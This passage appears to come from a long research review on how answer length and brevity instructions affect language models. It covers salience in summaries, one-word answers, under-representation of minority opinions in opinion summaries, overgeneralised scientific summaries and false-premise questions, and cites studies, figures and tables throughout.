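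The researchers also collected the answers in July and August 2026, when GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 all had successors or would soon have them. The models' age may not affect the lean much, though. GPT-4o has priority tilts of +0.35 and +0.22, close to the +0.31 and +0.21 of the much newer Kimi K3.

### Shortening as a probe

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of using length to reveal a model's priorities. They reasoned that a model with little room will drop the least important information first, so whatever remains in the shortest summary ranks highest. They had 13 models summarise medical trial abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. For each type of document, they wrote 10 to 21 questions, such as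 which condition a trial treated, and measured how much of the full answer each summary contained.

The models prioritized information in a clear order. For the medical trials, even 10-word summaries included the topic of the study and the condition, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The order barely changed when a model repeated the task.

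Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently gave them space. This counts against the simplest version of the majority suspicion, that models drop whatever is uncommon. It is a loose test, because a topic that few documents mention differs from an opinion that few people hold.

Trienes and colleagues also asked 18 specialists to rate the importance of each question. The models' choices matched these ratings only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24. All three physicians gave statistical results the top score of 5, but the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5. The specialists are an imperfect standard, since the astrophysicists among them hardly agreed with one another. When the models were asked to rate the questions themselves, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with what they kept, so a user can't reliably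 learn what a model would leave out by asking it.

When used on arguments, the probe doesn't fully separate rank from length. A model may keep a point under a 50-word cap because it ranks the point highly, or because the point takes only three words to state. "Uniforms reduce bullying" has both advantages. An argument about captive markets and the price of blazers might rank just as high but be too long to fit.

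### One-word answers

One-word answers make it easier to separate a model's preferences from the effect of the limit. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for a single word each time, either an example from one of 95 categories or simply a word of their choice. Most models answered every prompt eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for a tool, they answered "hammer" 95% of the time. When they could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

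Parikh then removed the one-word instruction and recorded the first example each reply gave. Oak led the trees with 95%, against 94% with the instruction in a matched comparison, and apple led the fruits about as often as before. So the limit did not cause the narrow range of answers. A longer reply can go on to mention other trees, such as maple, which the count ignores. On this evidence, length affects how much else the reader sees after a model's usual first example, but not which example comes first.

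Names were the exception, where the limit did change the answer. When asked for a painter in one word, the models said Picasso 59% of the time, but in free replies their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. This is apparently because "Picasso" suits a one-word reply better. It is a trivial case of the effect that the third suspicion predicts for arguments that need several steps.

The census also compares the models' answers with the first answers US undergraduates gave to similar prompts around 2004. In 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. When asked for a fruit, 14% of the students named oranges first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were oranges. Asking for a brief answer therefore reveals a favourite that most models share, though not necessarily the one most people would choose. When Parikh gave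 each model one vote, models and people had the same favourite in only 5 of 14 categories, and the models did not usually choose the most common word.

On contested political questions, the equivalent of a one-word answer is the forced choice, in which a model must tick "agree" or "disagree". Researchers relied on such tests for years before *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared them with open answers. The study used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and two models that are long obsolete, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

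GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23, when they had to write something like a blog post instead of answering a multiple-choice question. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. The blog-post prompts also required a clear stance, so the open format did not simply let the models stay neutral. On economic statements, about two-thirds of the changes went from left to right, and on social statements most went from authoritarian to libertarian.

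The one-way pattern may be due to acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists among the risks of multiple-choice tests. It may also be due to unstable answers. Röttger and colleagues found that slightly rewording the multiple-choice question led GPT-3.5 to give contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements.

Ten models often failed to pick an option when the prompt did not force them to choose. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Researchers then added lines such as "Only answer with the label" to get a usable result, and the recorded answers no longer included those arguments.

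The problem persists in later work. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that constraining the answers led to unpredictable results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the answer format can still change a model's political position, as can having the model write out an answer first.

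## Do minority opinions disappear first in summaries?

Researchers can test whether brevity favours majority views more easily on summaries of many people's opinions than on chatbot answers, because they have the source texts and can count how many people hold each view. If a model summarises comments from 100 parents, 15 of whom object to uniforms on religious grounds, anyone can check whether the summary mentions the objection and how much space it gets.

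Studies of this kind mostly find that summaries represent minority opinions worse than majority ones. It is less clear whether minority opinions get less space than a proportional summary would give them, and researchers have hardly tested whether summary length is the cause.

### A thousand opinions on tariffs

The largest test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). For each of ten questions, on topics such as tipping, vaccination and refugees, the researchers asked 300 people in the United States for a written opinion. Five language models summarised these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on measures including representativeness, meaning how far it reflected their own perspective.

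The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which reads an opinion and a summary and predicts the rating. It let them score summaries by 18 models against every opinion that had gone into each summary.

To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would do good or harm, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways:

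- Self-identified: the writer answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who were unsure counted as part of the majority.
- Outlier: software converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and picked out roughly the tenth of each group that least resembled their neighbours.

The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored for representativeness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

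| Minority group | Opinions summarised | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified, tariffs | 1,000 | up to 0.08 |
| Self-identified, AI | 1,000 | about 0.02 |
| Outliers, tariffs | 1,000 | 0.03 on average |
| Outliers, AI | 1,000 | 0.04 on average |
| Outliers, all ten questions | 300 | 0.031 to 0.040, depending on the model |
| Random groups of the same size, all ten questions | 300 | 0.001 on average |

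Self-identified minorities scored lower with every model. Outliers scored lower with most models when the input was 1,000 opinions, and with every model when averaged over the ten questions. The models differ little, with GPT-5 and a Qwen model small enough to run on a phone both falling between 0.031 and 0.040, which suggests that the cause is not specific to one company's training.

The gap is consistent but small. It averages 0.036 over all models, or about 0.3 of a point out of five on the original rating, since one unit on this scale equals eight rating points. The gap is also a prediction, because the people who wrote the 1,000 opinions never saw the summaries. DeliberationJudge's predictions of representativeness correlated with human ratings at 0.47 on the ten questions it was trained on and at 0.20 on two new ones.

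The groups picked out by the two definitions overlap by less than 10%. Many people who felt out of step had written something ordinary, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Most of the outliers did not think of themselves as a minority. One liked tariffs because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI for help with brewing kombucha.

The first suspicion about short summaries is that they leave out the views of people on the less popular side of a question, and neither group quite fits that description. The researchers asked everyone whether they expected tariffs to do good or harm, but they used the answers to look for outliers within each camp, so some of the tariff outliers hold the majority position for an unusual reason.

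### What a proportional summary would leave out

One objection to these findings is that a summary should reflect proportions, so rare opinions should get less room than common ones. This objection is hard to rebut for the outliers. If 1,000 people share a 200-word summary equally, each person's share is a fifth of a word. Under this proportional rule, a 20-word statement about kombucha needs 100 supporters, and it has one. There are about 100 outliers, but the software chose them for being unlike other people, so no single statement has their combined support. The random groups in the table show that the gap does not come from the size of the minority group, but they don't show that it is unfair.

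The reply fails when a summary leaves out the opinion of a large group. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A summary could take every sentence from a real review and still leave the reader unaware that two in five reviewers complained.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) discusses both proportionality and a second standard for selecting ideas, which is to maximize the number of people who approve of at least one selected idea. Under either standard, a three-sentence summary of the hotel reviews must include a sentence about noise and has no room for a complaint that only one guest made.

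The two standards differ on how much space a summary should give to a view it includes. *ThreadSumm* (2026), a method for summarising online discussions, counts a cluster of similar comments as covered if at least one sentence of the summary matches it. If 40% of a hotel's guests complained about noise, a summary with nine sentences of praise and one about noise would pass that test, though only a tenth of the text would reflect their complaint.

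Researchers can also count arguments instead of people. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. They map which arguments in a debate support or attack each proposal, then check whether a proposal that faced net opposition in the debate still faces it in the summary. In their worked example, only a quarter of the relevant arguments favour a proposal, but a summary that omits the attacks makes the support look unanimous. This measure fits chatbot answers well because it counts an argument once even if ten speakers repeat it. But it is hard to automate. Their human coders agreed on only 77% of the relations between arguments, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they used to map the debates, was right 68% of the time.

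### Where the loss exceeds proportion

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* tested in 2023 whether nine models represent groups proportionally in summaries. A summary failed if any group's share of it was below 80% of that group's share of the source. GPT-4's summaries failed on about 75% of the Amazon product review sets and 39% of the Yelp review sets.

The test is strict. Each Amazon set contained eight reviews, grouped by star rating. If the reviews are equally long, a lone two-star review makes up 12.5% of the source and needs 10% of the summary to pass, which is five words in a 50-word summary.

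People did not do much better. The researchers compared 100 human-written summaries with summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, using three automatic methods to trace the text back to groups of reviewers. The table shows the share of summaries that failed.

| Reviews and tracing method | Human-written | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shared words | 95% | 68% |
| Amazon, BERTScore | 95% | 77% |
| Amazon, BARTScore | 92% | 93% |
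| Yelp, shared words | 68% | 21% |
| Yelp, BERTScore | 53% | 36% |
| Yelp, BARTScore | 56% | 64% |

The human summaries were worse on two of the methods and slightly better on the third, so people write lopsided summaries too. But a summary also fails this test if it underrepresents the majority, so the failure rates measure imbalance in general and cannot show that small groups are underrepresented most.

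Li and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2024, when they asked thirteen models for summaries of 50 words, or 100 for news articles. They used software to estimate how likely each review was to support each sentence of the summary, then averaged those estimates into a score for each review. Under their rule that a summary should cover every review equally, reviews on both sides should have the same average score. If one group scores below the average for all reviews, it has lost more coverage than its small size explains.

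Six of the models have separate published figures for sets of Amazon reviews in which one sentiment dominates. The table shows how far the minority sentiment's score was above or below the average.

| Model | Positive reviews in mostly negative sets | Negative reviews in mostly positive sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.067 | +0.019 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.034 | −0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.077 | −0.011 |
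| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.047 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.076 | −0.005 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.065 | −0.029 |

The minority scored below average in 11 of the 12 cases, which is the best evidence that models represent minorities less than their proportion would imply. For scale, the average deviation was 0.14 when Li and colleagues deliberately picked sentences to make the summaries as unfair as possible.

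Sentiment mattered as well as size. Five of the six models lost more of the minority opinion when it was positive than when it was negative. Gemma 2 preserved negative minority opinions fairly well, but not positive ones.

Similar reviews have an advantage on this measure because one sentence can match all of them. The majority may score well partly because its reviews repeat the same two or three points. A summariser that selects widely shared points would then favour the majority even without a bias toward its position. Minority opinions would still be lost, but the remedy would be different.

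In the other datasets, the favoured side depended more on the type of text. All thirteen models over-represented left-leaning tweets, and most over-represented right-leaning news articles. Prevalence does not explain these leanings, because Li and colleagues balanced the samples so that each side dominated equally often. In an example from *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), the source articles were split equally between left, centre and right, but the summary was 11% left, 33% centre and 56% right.

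Li and colleagues also built summaries from randomly chosen sentences, which gives a chance baseline that the chatbot experiments lack. On news articles for and against a claim, the average imbalance within a summary was 0.018 for the random sentences and between 0.112 and 0.142 for the models. The random summaries probably look more balanced than they are, because a sentence copied from one article has little support in the others, which keeps every score low and the differences between scores small. On the Amazon reviews, the models were only slightly worse than chance, at 0.068 to 0.088 compared with 0.062.

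### Poor reading, merging or too few words

A minority opinion could go missing from a summary because the model overlooks it in a long input, blends it into a sentence about what most people think, or runs out of room. These causes need different remedies, and only the last involves length defaults.

The evidence that models read long inputs poorly is mixed. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the average quality of the summaries rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers take the levelling off as a sign that models make poor use of longer inputs, but it could also mean that after 100 opinions on tipping, the next 200 add little.

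Two other results from the same study count against poor reading as the main cause. With inputs of 500 and 1,000 comments, an opinion's position in the list did not consistently affect how well the summary represented it. The gap for outliers was also about as large with 300 opinions as with 1,000, although the 1,000-opinion input covered only two of the ten questions. If models lost track of unusual opinions in long inputs, the gap should widen as the input grows.

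A shopping or travel assistant typically searches a large collection of reviews and passes only the best matches to the model, so some opinions never reach it. Thakur and colleagues compared the sentiment of 20 retrieved reviews with that of all reviews of the same hotel, car or topic. With an ordinary search, the two differed by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 steps on a seven-step scale.

Much of this error arose because only 27% to 43% of the retrieved reviews were about the right subject, not because of majority opinion. For hotels, keeping only the relevant reviews reduced the error by 46%. Choosing among those to match the overall spread of opinion reduced the remaining error by 63%. A panel of five language models compared summaries based on five reviews chosen this way with summaries based on an ordinary search. The panel preferred the matched version in 51 cases and the ordinary one in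 8, but called 97 a tie, so better retrieval often makes no visible difference to the text.

#### Merging into a consensus

Suppose one parent accepts uniforms if they are cheap, another if girls may wear trousers, and a third only for younger children. The summary "Parents broadly support uniforms" covers all three parents but omits their conditions. This is consensus merging, in which a summariser replaces several similar opinions with one statement that roughly fits them all. A count of supporters and opponents would miss this loss, because every parent was a supporter and the summary reports support.

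Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, argue that this step is where summaries go wrong: models have the information but combine it badly. Their remedy takes the combining away from the model that writes the summary. They tested it on 914 films with an average of 94 critics' reviews each:

1. A language model records whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and visuals.
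2. A formula finds the set of seven verdicts that disagrees least with all the critics taken together.
3. A language model turns these verdicts into a paragraph.

They compared this with a single prompt that contained all the reviews and asked for a synthesis. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten for contrast (whether they show that critics disagreed) and prevalence (whether they convey how common each opinion was).

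| Model | Contrast, single prompt | Contrast, merged verdicts | Prevalence, single prompt | Prevalence, merged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

The two Llama models improved greatly, the Qwen models barely changed, and GPT-5 got worse. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that explicit merging makes up for a weak model. That seems right but incomplete, because part of the improvement came from the Llama models writing a summary at all. On the film they use as an example, both Llama models responded to the single prompt with programming instructions.

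Step 2 has a more serious problem. In the form Aghaebe and colleagues describe, the formula is nearly equivalent to majority voting, although they present it as an alternative. Each of the seven aspects adds to the total disagreement separately. If 60 critics like the script and 34 do not, the verdict "good" conflicts with 34 critics and the verdict "bad" with 60, so the formula selects "good". Only an exact tie produces a mixed verdict, so the 34 dissenting opinions are dropped before the model starts writing.

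The high contrast scores may therefore reflect how the summaries set strong visuals against a weak plot, which reads like disagreement even if every critic held both opinions. For the film *The Words*, GPT-5's single-prompt summary reported that the performances received some praise amid a poor reception. Its summary from merged verdicts called the performances committed, presenting some critics' opinion as a fact about the film.

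*REFER* (2025) tested a simpler remedy, prompting the model to state how common each opinion is before summarizing. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, this lowered measured bias by 5% to 14% in three GPT models, but raised it by 14% in Llama 3 8B and by 3% in Llama 3 70B. The weaker models may have miscounted and then relied on the wrong numbers.

Quoting people avoids merging their opinions, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for choosing which opinions to quote. If there are seven places, two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy a weak rule, which then doesn't constrain the choice of the other five. A balanced rule like the one behind PROSE prevents this, but it can select several opinions that make the same point, so the study adds a diversity requirement.

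#### Too few words

Merging saves words, so a tight limit probably encourages it. Testing this requires giving a model the same opinions several times and changing only the length of the summary. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* did this on a small scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised tweets about the allergy drug Claritin in one, three or five sentences, and the researchers checked whether the summaries represented male and female users proportionally. One-sentence summaries were the least fair, which is consistent with brevity reducing fairness. However, three-sentence summaries were the fairest, and a shortage of words cannot explain why five-sentence summaries did worse.

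The result comes from one model, now long obsolete, and the groups compared were men and women, who may well have had the same opinions about an allergy drug. It therefore has little bearing on whether short summaries drop minority views.

More recent studies have varied factors other than summary length. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* varied the number of opinions and asked only for "an overall summary", which left the length to each model's default. Thakur and colleagues varied which reviews the model received and how many. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) also changed the input, and reports that a small, balanced selection of reviews leads to summaries that overemphasise the majority less. Aghaebe and colleagues gave every model the same 200-token limit so that differences in length would not affect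 the comparison.

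## Do qualifications and corrections disappear in short answers?

A summary can distort a claim by leaving out the words that limit it. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". The second version is three words shorter, but it covers anyone who might take the treatment rather than only the patients in one study.

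The shorter sentence is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most". Generics are ambiguous. "Children like sweets", for example, can mean that some, most or all children do. Generics are also the natural form for a brief argument, such as "Uniforms reduce bullying".

Short answers may also favour unqualified claims over qualified ones. Most of the evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers, because researchers can check those against the original wording.

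### Summaries that claim more than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from leading broader journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full articles were all clinical studies.

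Two coders marked a text as generalised if at least one of its conclusions took any of these forms:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding from the people studied to people now;
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a therapy.

A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

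A generalised conclusion isn't necessarily wrong, and 54% of the original abstracts had one. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether each summary went further than its source, and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the conclusion. The medical abstracts are the clearest test because their authors wrote cautiously. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, and how many of their summaries by the newer models and GPT-4 Turbo did.

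| Source of the text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The overgeneralisation rate, which subtracts the 20% in the originals, ranged from 26% to 73% for the three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3). Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the originals, while GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not. Models rarely made the opposite mistake. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

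The strangest result is in the right-hand column. Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26 times). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation.

The study also compared the models' summaries with human ones from NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarise medical research for other experts. The human summaries of the 100 clinical articles did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

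Reading the odds as probabilities exaggerates the difference. If 30% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share. The figure also pools very different models. Based on the published coefficients, the odds were about twice the human odds for GPT-4 Turbo used through its developer interface and about 29 times for DeepSeek. The human summaries were also a demanding comparison because specialists wrote them for doctors. University press offices have more reason to oversell a finding and might have generalised more often.

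### Does a lack of space explain it?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, so their experiment can't show whether brevity causes overgeneralisation. Several details suggest that it isn't the main cause. Changing "was" to "is" saves no words. Asking for accuracy didn't reduce the space the models had, yet most of them overgeneralised more when asked. A single generalised conclusion was enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted.

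Some of the overgeneral sentences are longer than the originals. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk, which turns a correlation into a cause. Its sentence has 28 words, three more than the original.

In other cases, qualifications did disappear as the text got shorter. A 43-word conclusion about the diabetes drug dulaglutide gave the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the 26-week duration and the other medicines the young patients might be taking. Llama 3.3's 18-word version omitted all of these details but added that the drug was "safe", which the original sentence did not say.

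Newer models also drop qualifications, even when they have far more room than they need. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time, with up to 3,500 tokens for each answer. In one radiology example, lung disease was a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

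GPT-5.4 mini judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. The table shows how often the two versions differed in certainty, in either direction.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as newspaper text | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
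| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The effect can build up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, certainty rose in 20% of them after one round and in 40% after five. This matters when one model summarises another's summary.

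These rates include slight differences, and how certain an answer sounds depends partly on the reader. The 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another. The judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

Belem and colleagues suggest that length may play some part, since dropping a hedge also shortens the sentence. But style seems to matter more in their newspaper task. Claude and Gemini followed the conventions of science journalism, using openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and the original verbs, and distorted less.

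The two studies had different results on remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to zero instead of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest next word, the equivalent of a temperature of zero, made distortion worse. They also found that some instructions reduced distortion without eliminating it, whereas asking for accuracy made the problem worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Claude's good results in that earlier study did not clearly carry over to the later one. The studies used different models and measured different things, one the scope of a claim and the other its certainty, so neither a temperature of zero nor added instructions are safe to recommend in general.

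Human authors also sound more confident in the short parts of their papers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used the open model GPT-OSS 120B to score how strongly the main result was stated in different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was similarly strong across sections.

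This comparison holds the authors and the study constant, which most of the others don't. But an abstract also has to attract readers, so its confidence may come from its purpose and not its length. Thelwall also relied on one model's scores and did not check them against human readers, because he wanted to know how a language model would interpret the text. The result does suggest that some qualifications are also lost before a chatbot starts writing, if it can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

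Ordinary checks for errors can miss lost qualifications. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of scientific summaries at several levels of compression, reports that the versions contradicted each other at most 0.4% of the time. But "The treatment is effective" claims more than "The treatment was effective in this study" without contradicting it, so a test for contradictions wouldn't flag the change.

### When the question contains the mistake

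A user's question can also rest on a false assumption that the answer needs to correct. The best-known test of brevity in this situation is *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Giskard, a French company that sells AI testing. It includes 876 test questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections, when no country has such a plan.

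The researchers told the model to answer "briefly", "in a few words" or in similar terms for about half of the questions, and gave it a neutral instruction or none for the rest. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voted on whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

Of the 17 models, 11 were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, including GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 4 Maverick, both Mistral models and all three Claude models. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference. The headline figure of a 20% drop in resistance is the largest for any model, and a typical model lost less.

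Giskard has a commercial interest in finding faults like this, and its blog post about the results ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. But it released the code and a public set of questions, so others can repeat the test. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French state investment bank Bpifrance helped fund the work.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) proposes that brevity does harm because a rebuttal takes more words than a false answer. A model can go along with the question about elite units by writing only "Italy". To correct it properly, the model would have to say that the plan doesn't exist, explain that the story came from a satirical site and perhaps describe what is true.

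This is plausible, but an answer also passed if it said that the model knew of no such plan. "I know of no such plan" is only six words, short enough for a brief answer, so the models that failed did not always lack the room to be right. Perhaps a request for a few words makes the question look like a quiz item that calls for the name of a country. Reporting the length of the answers or comparing several word limits would help to separate the two explanations, but Le Jeune and colleagues did neither.

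Making an answer longer doesn't by itself solve the problem. The paper's example of a bad answer to the elite units question is elaborate, and describes a secret agreement, code-named "Colère", between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni.

False premises still mislead newer models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) compared models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their predecessors from about 18 months earlier and found little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination. Models that reason before answering were better at debunking a false claim when a user stated it outright, but no better at noticing one hidden in a leading question. Berenstein doesn't report separate figures for the brevity instruction, so it is unclear whether the instruction's effect has persisted.

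The Decoder (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 pushed back on only about 45% of the 100 nonsensical questions in BullshitBench, and GPT-5.5 Pro on about 35%. One question asked how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code would affect customer retention. These results show that models often fail to object even without Phare's instruction to be brief, though this benchmark doesn't test length either.

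Contested questions often contain a premise that is disputed rather than false. Someone might ask why school uniforms cost so much, although people disagree about whether uniforms cost families money or save it. A one-line answer that blames a monopoly supplier accepts one side's argument without appearing to take a side. Phare's results suggest that brevity makes such an answer more likely, but its questions came from satire, and nobody seems to have run the same test with disputed premises.

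### Empty and substantive hedges

There are good reasons to shorten answers. Poddar and colleagues marked up answers to factual questions and found that about 18% of the text was irrelevant and another 5% was politeness or offers of further help. When they told models to give only the minimal answer, responses became up to 88% shorter and matched the reference answers better.

Part of that improvement comes from how the score is calculated. It measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and it penalises extra words. The reference answers were very short, averaging between 4 and 68 tokens across datasets, so trimming almost any long answer would raise its score. The score would also penalise a useful qualification that the reference lacked. The result shows that models can keep a simple fact while writing far less, but it provides little evidence about whether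 they keep the conditions under which a claim is true.

A similar objection applies to hedges. Many of the cautious phrases in long answers, such as "it is important to note that this is a complex issue", tell the reader nothing, so omitting them does no harm. To judge what a short answer has lost, one has to separate words that change the claim from words that only soften it. The table does this for some invented claims about uniforms.

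| Sentence | Words | What the addition does |
|---|---|---|
| Uniforms reduce bullying. | 3 | – |
| It is important to note that uniforms reduce bullying. | 9 | Nothing |
| Uniforms may reduce bullying. | 4 | Softens the tone |
| Uniforms reduce bullying over clothes. | 5 | Limits the kind of bullying |
| Uniforms reduce bullying in primary schools. | 6 | Limits the pupils |
| One study found that uniforms reduced bullying. | 7 | Tells the reader how much evidence there is |

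One way to tell whether a qualification is substantive is to imagine a finding that might contradict the claim. A study that found no effect in secondary schools would count against "Uniforms reduce bullying" but not against "Uniforms reduce bullying in primary schools", so "in primary schools" is a substantive qualification. By contrast, hardly any finding could refute "Uniforms may reduce bullying".

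The test depends on context, so a list of hedging words can't replace it. When a radiologist writes that a shadow may be due to lung disease, the doctor learns from "may" not to rule out other causes yet. The same word adds almost no information when everyone already knows the answer is uncertain.

The substantive versions in the table are only two to four words longer than the flat claim. Explaining fully which schools and what evidence are involved would take far more words, but a 50-word answer has room for "over clothes". A tight limit therefore explains the loss of a detailed qualification better than the loss of a brief one.

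Models can keep hedging words while dropping the qualifications that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneral summaries often contained words such as "may" and "suggests". One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat each day than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not" significantly increase them. The summary sounds more cautious than the original, but the present tense turns a study's result into a general claim. Counting hedging words would miss this change.

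Readers notice some of these differences. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated on five-point scales how widely it applied and how credible it was. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

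The smallest qualification, changing "is" to "was", narrowed claims without making them less credible. Across all groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points, and hedges lowered them by 0.30. Compared with generics, the past tense made claims very slightly more credible, by 0.05 points, while hedges made them less credible, by 0.14.

People also read the same generic differently. The table compares each group's ratings of generics with those of laypeople.

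| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may expect readers to infer the missing limits, as colleagues would. Laypeople infer fewer of them, and the two models rated such claims as even broader and more credible than laypeople did. This pattern fits the earlier finding that models readily turn qualified results into generics, though rating claims in a survey is different from writing a summary.

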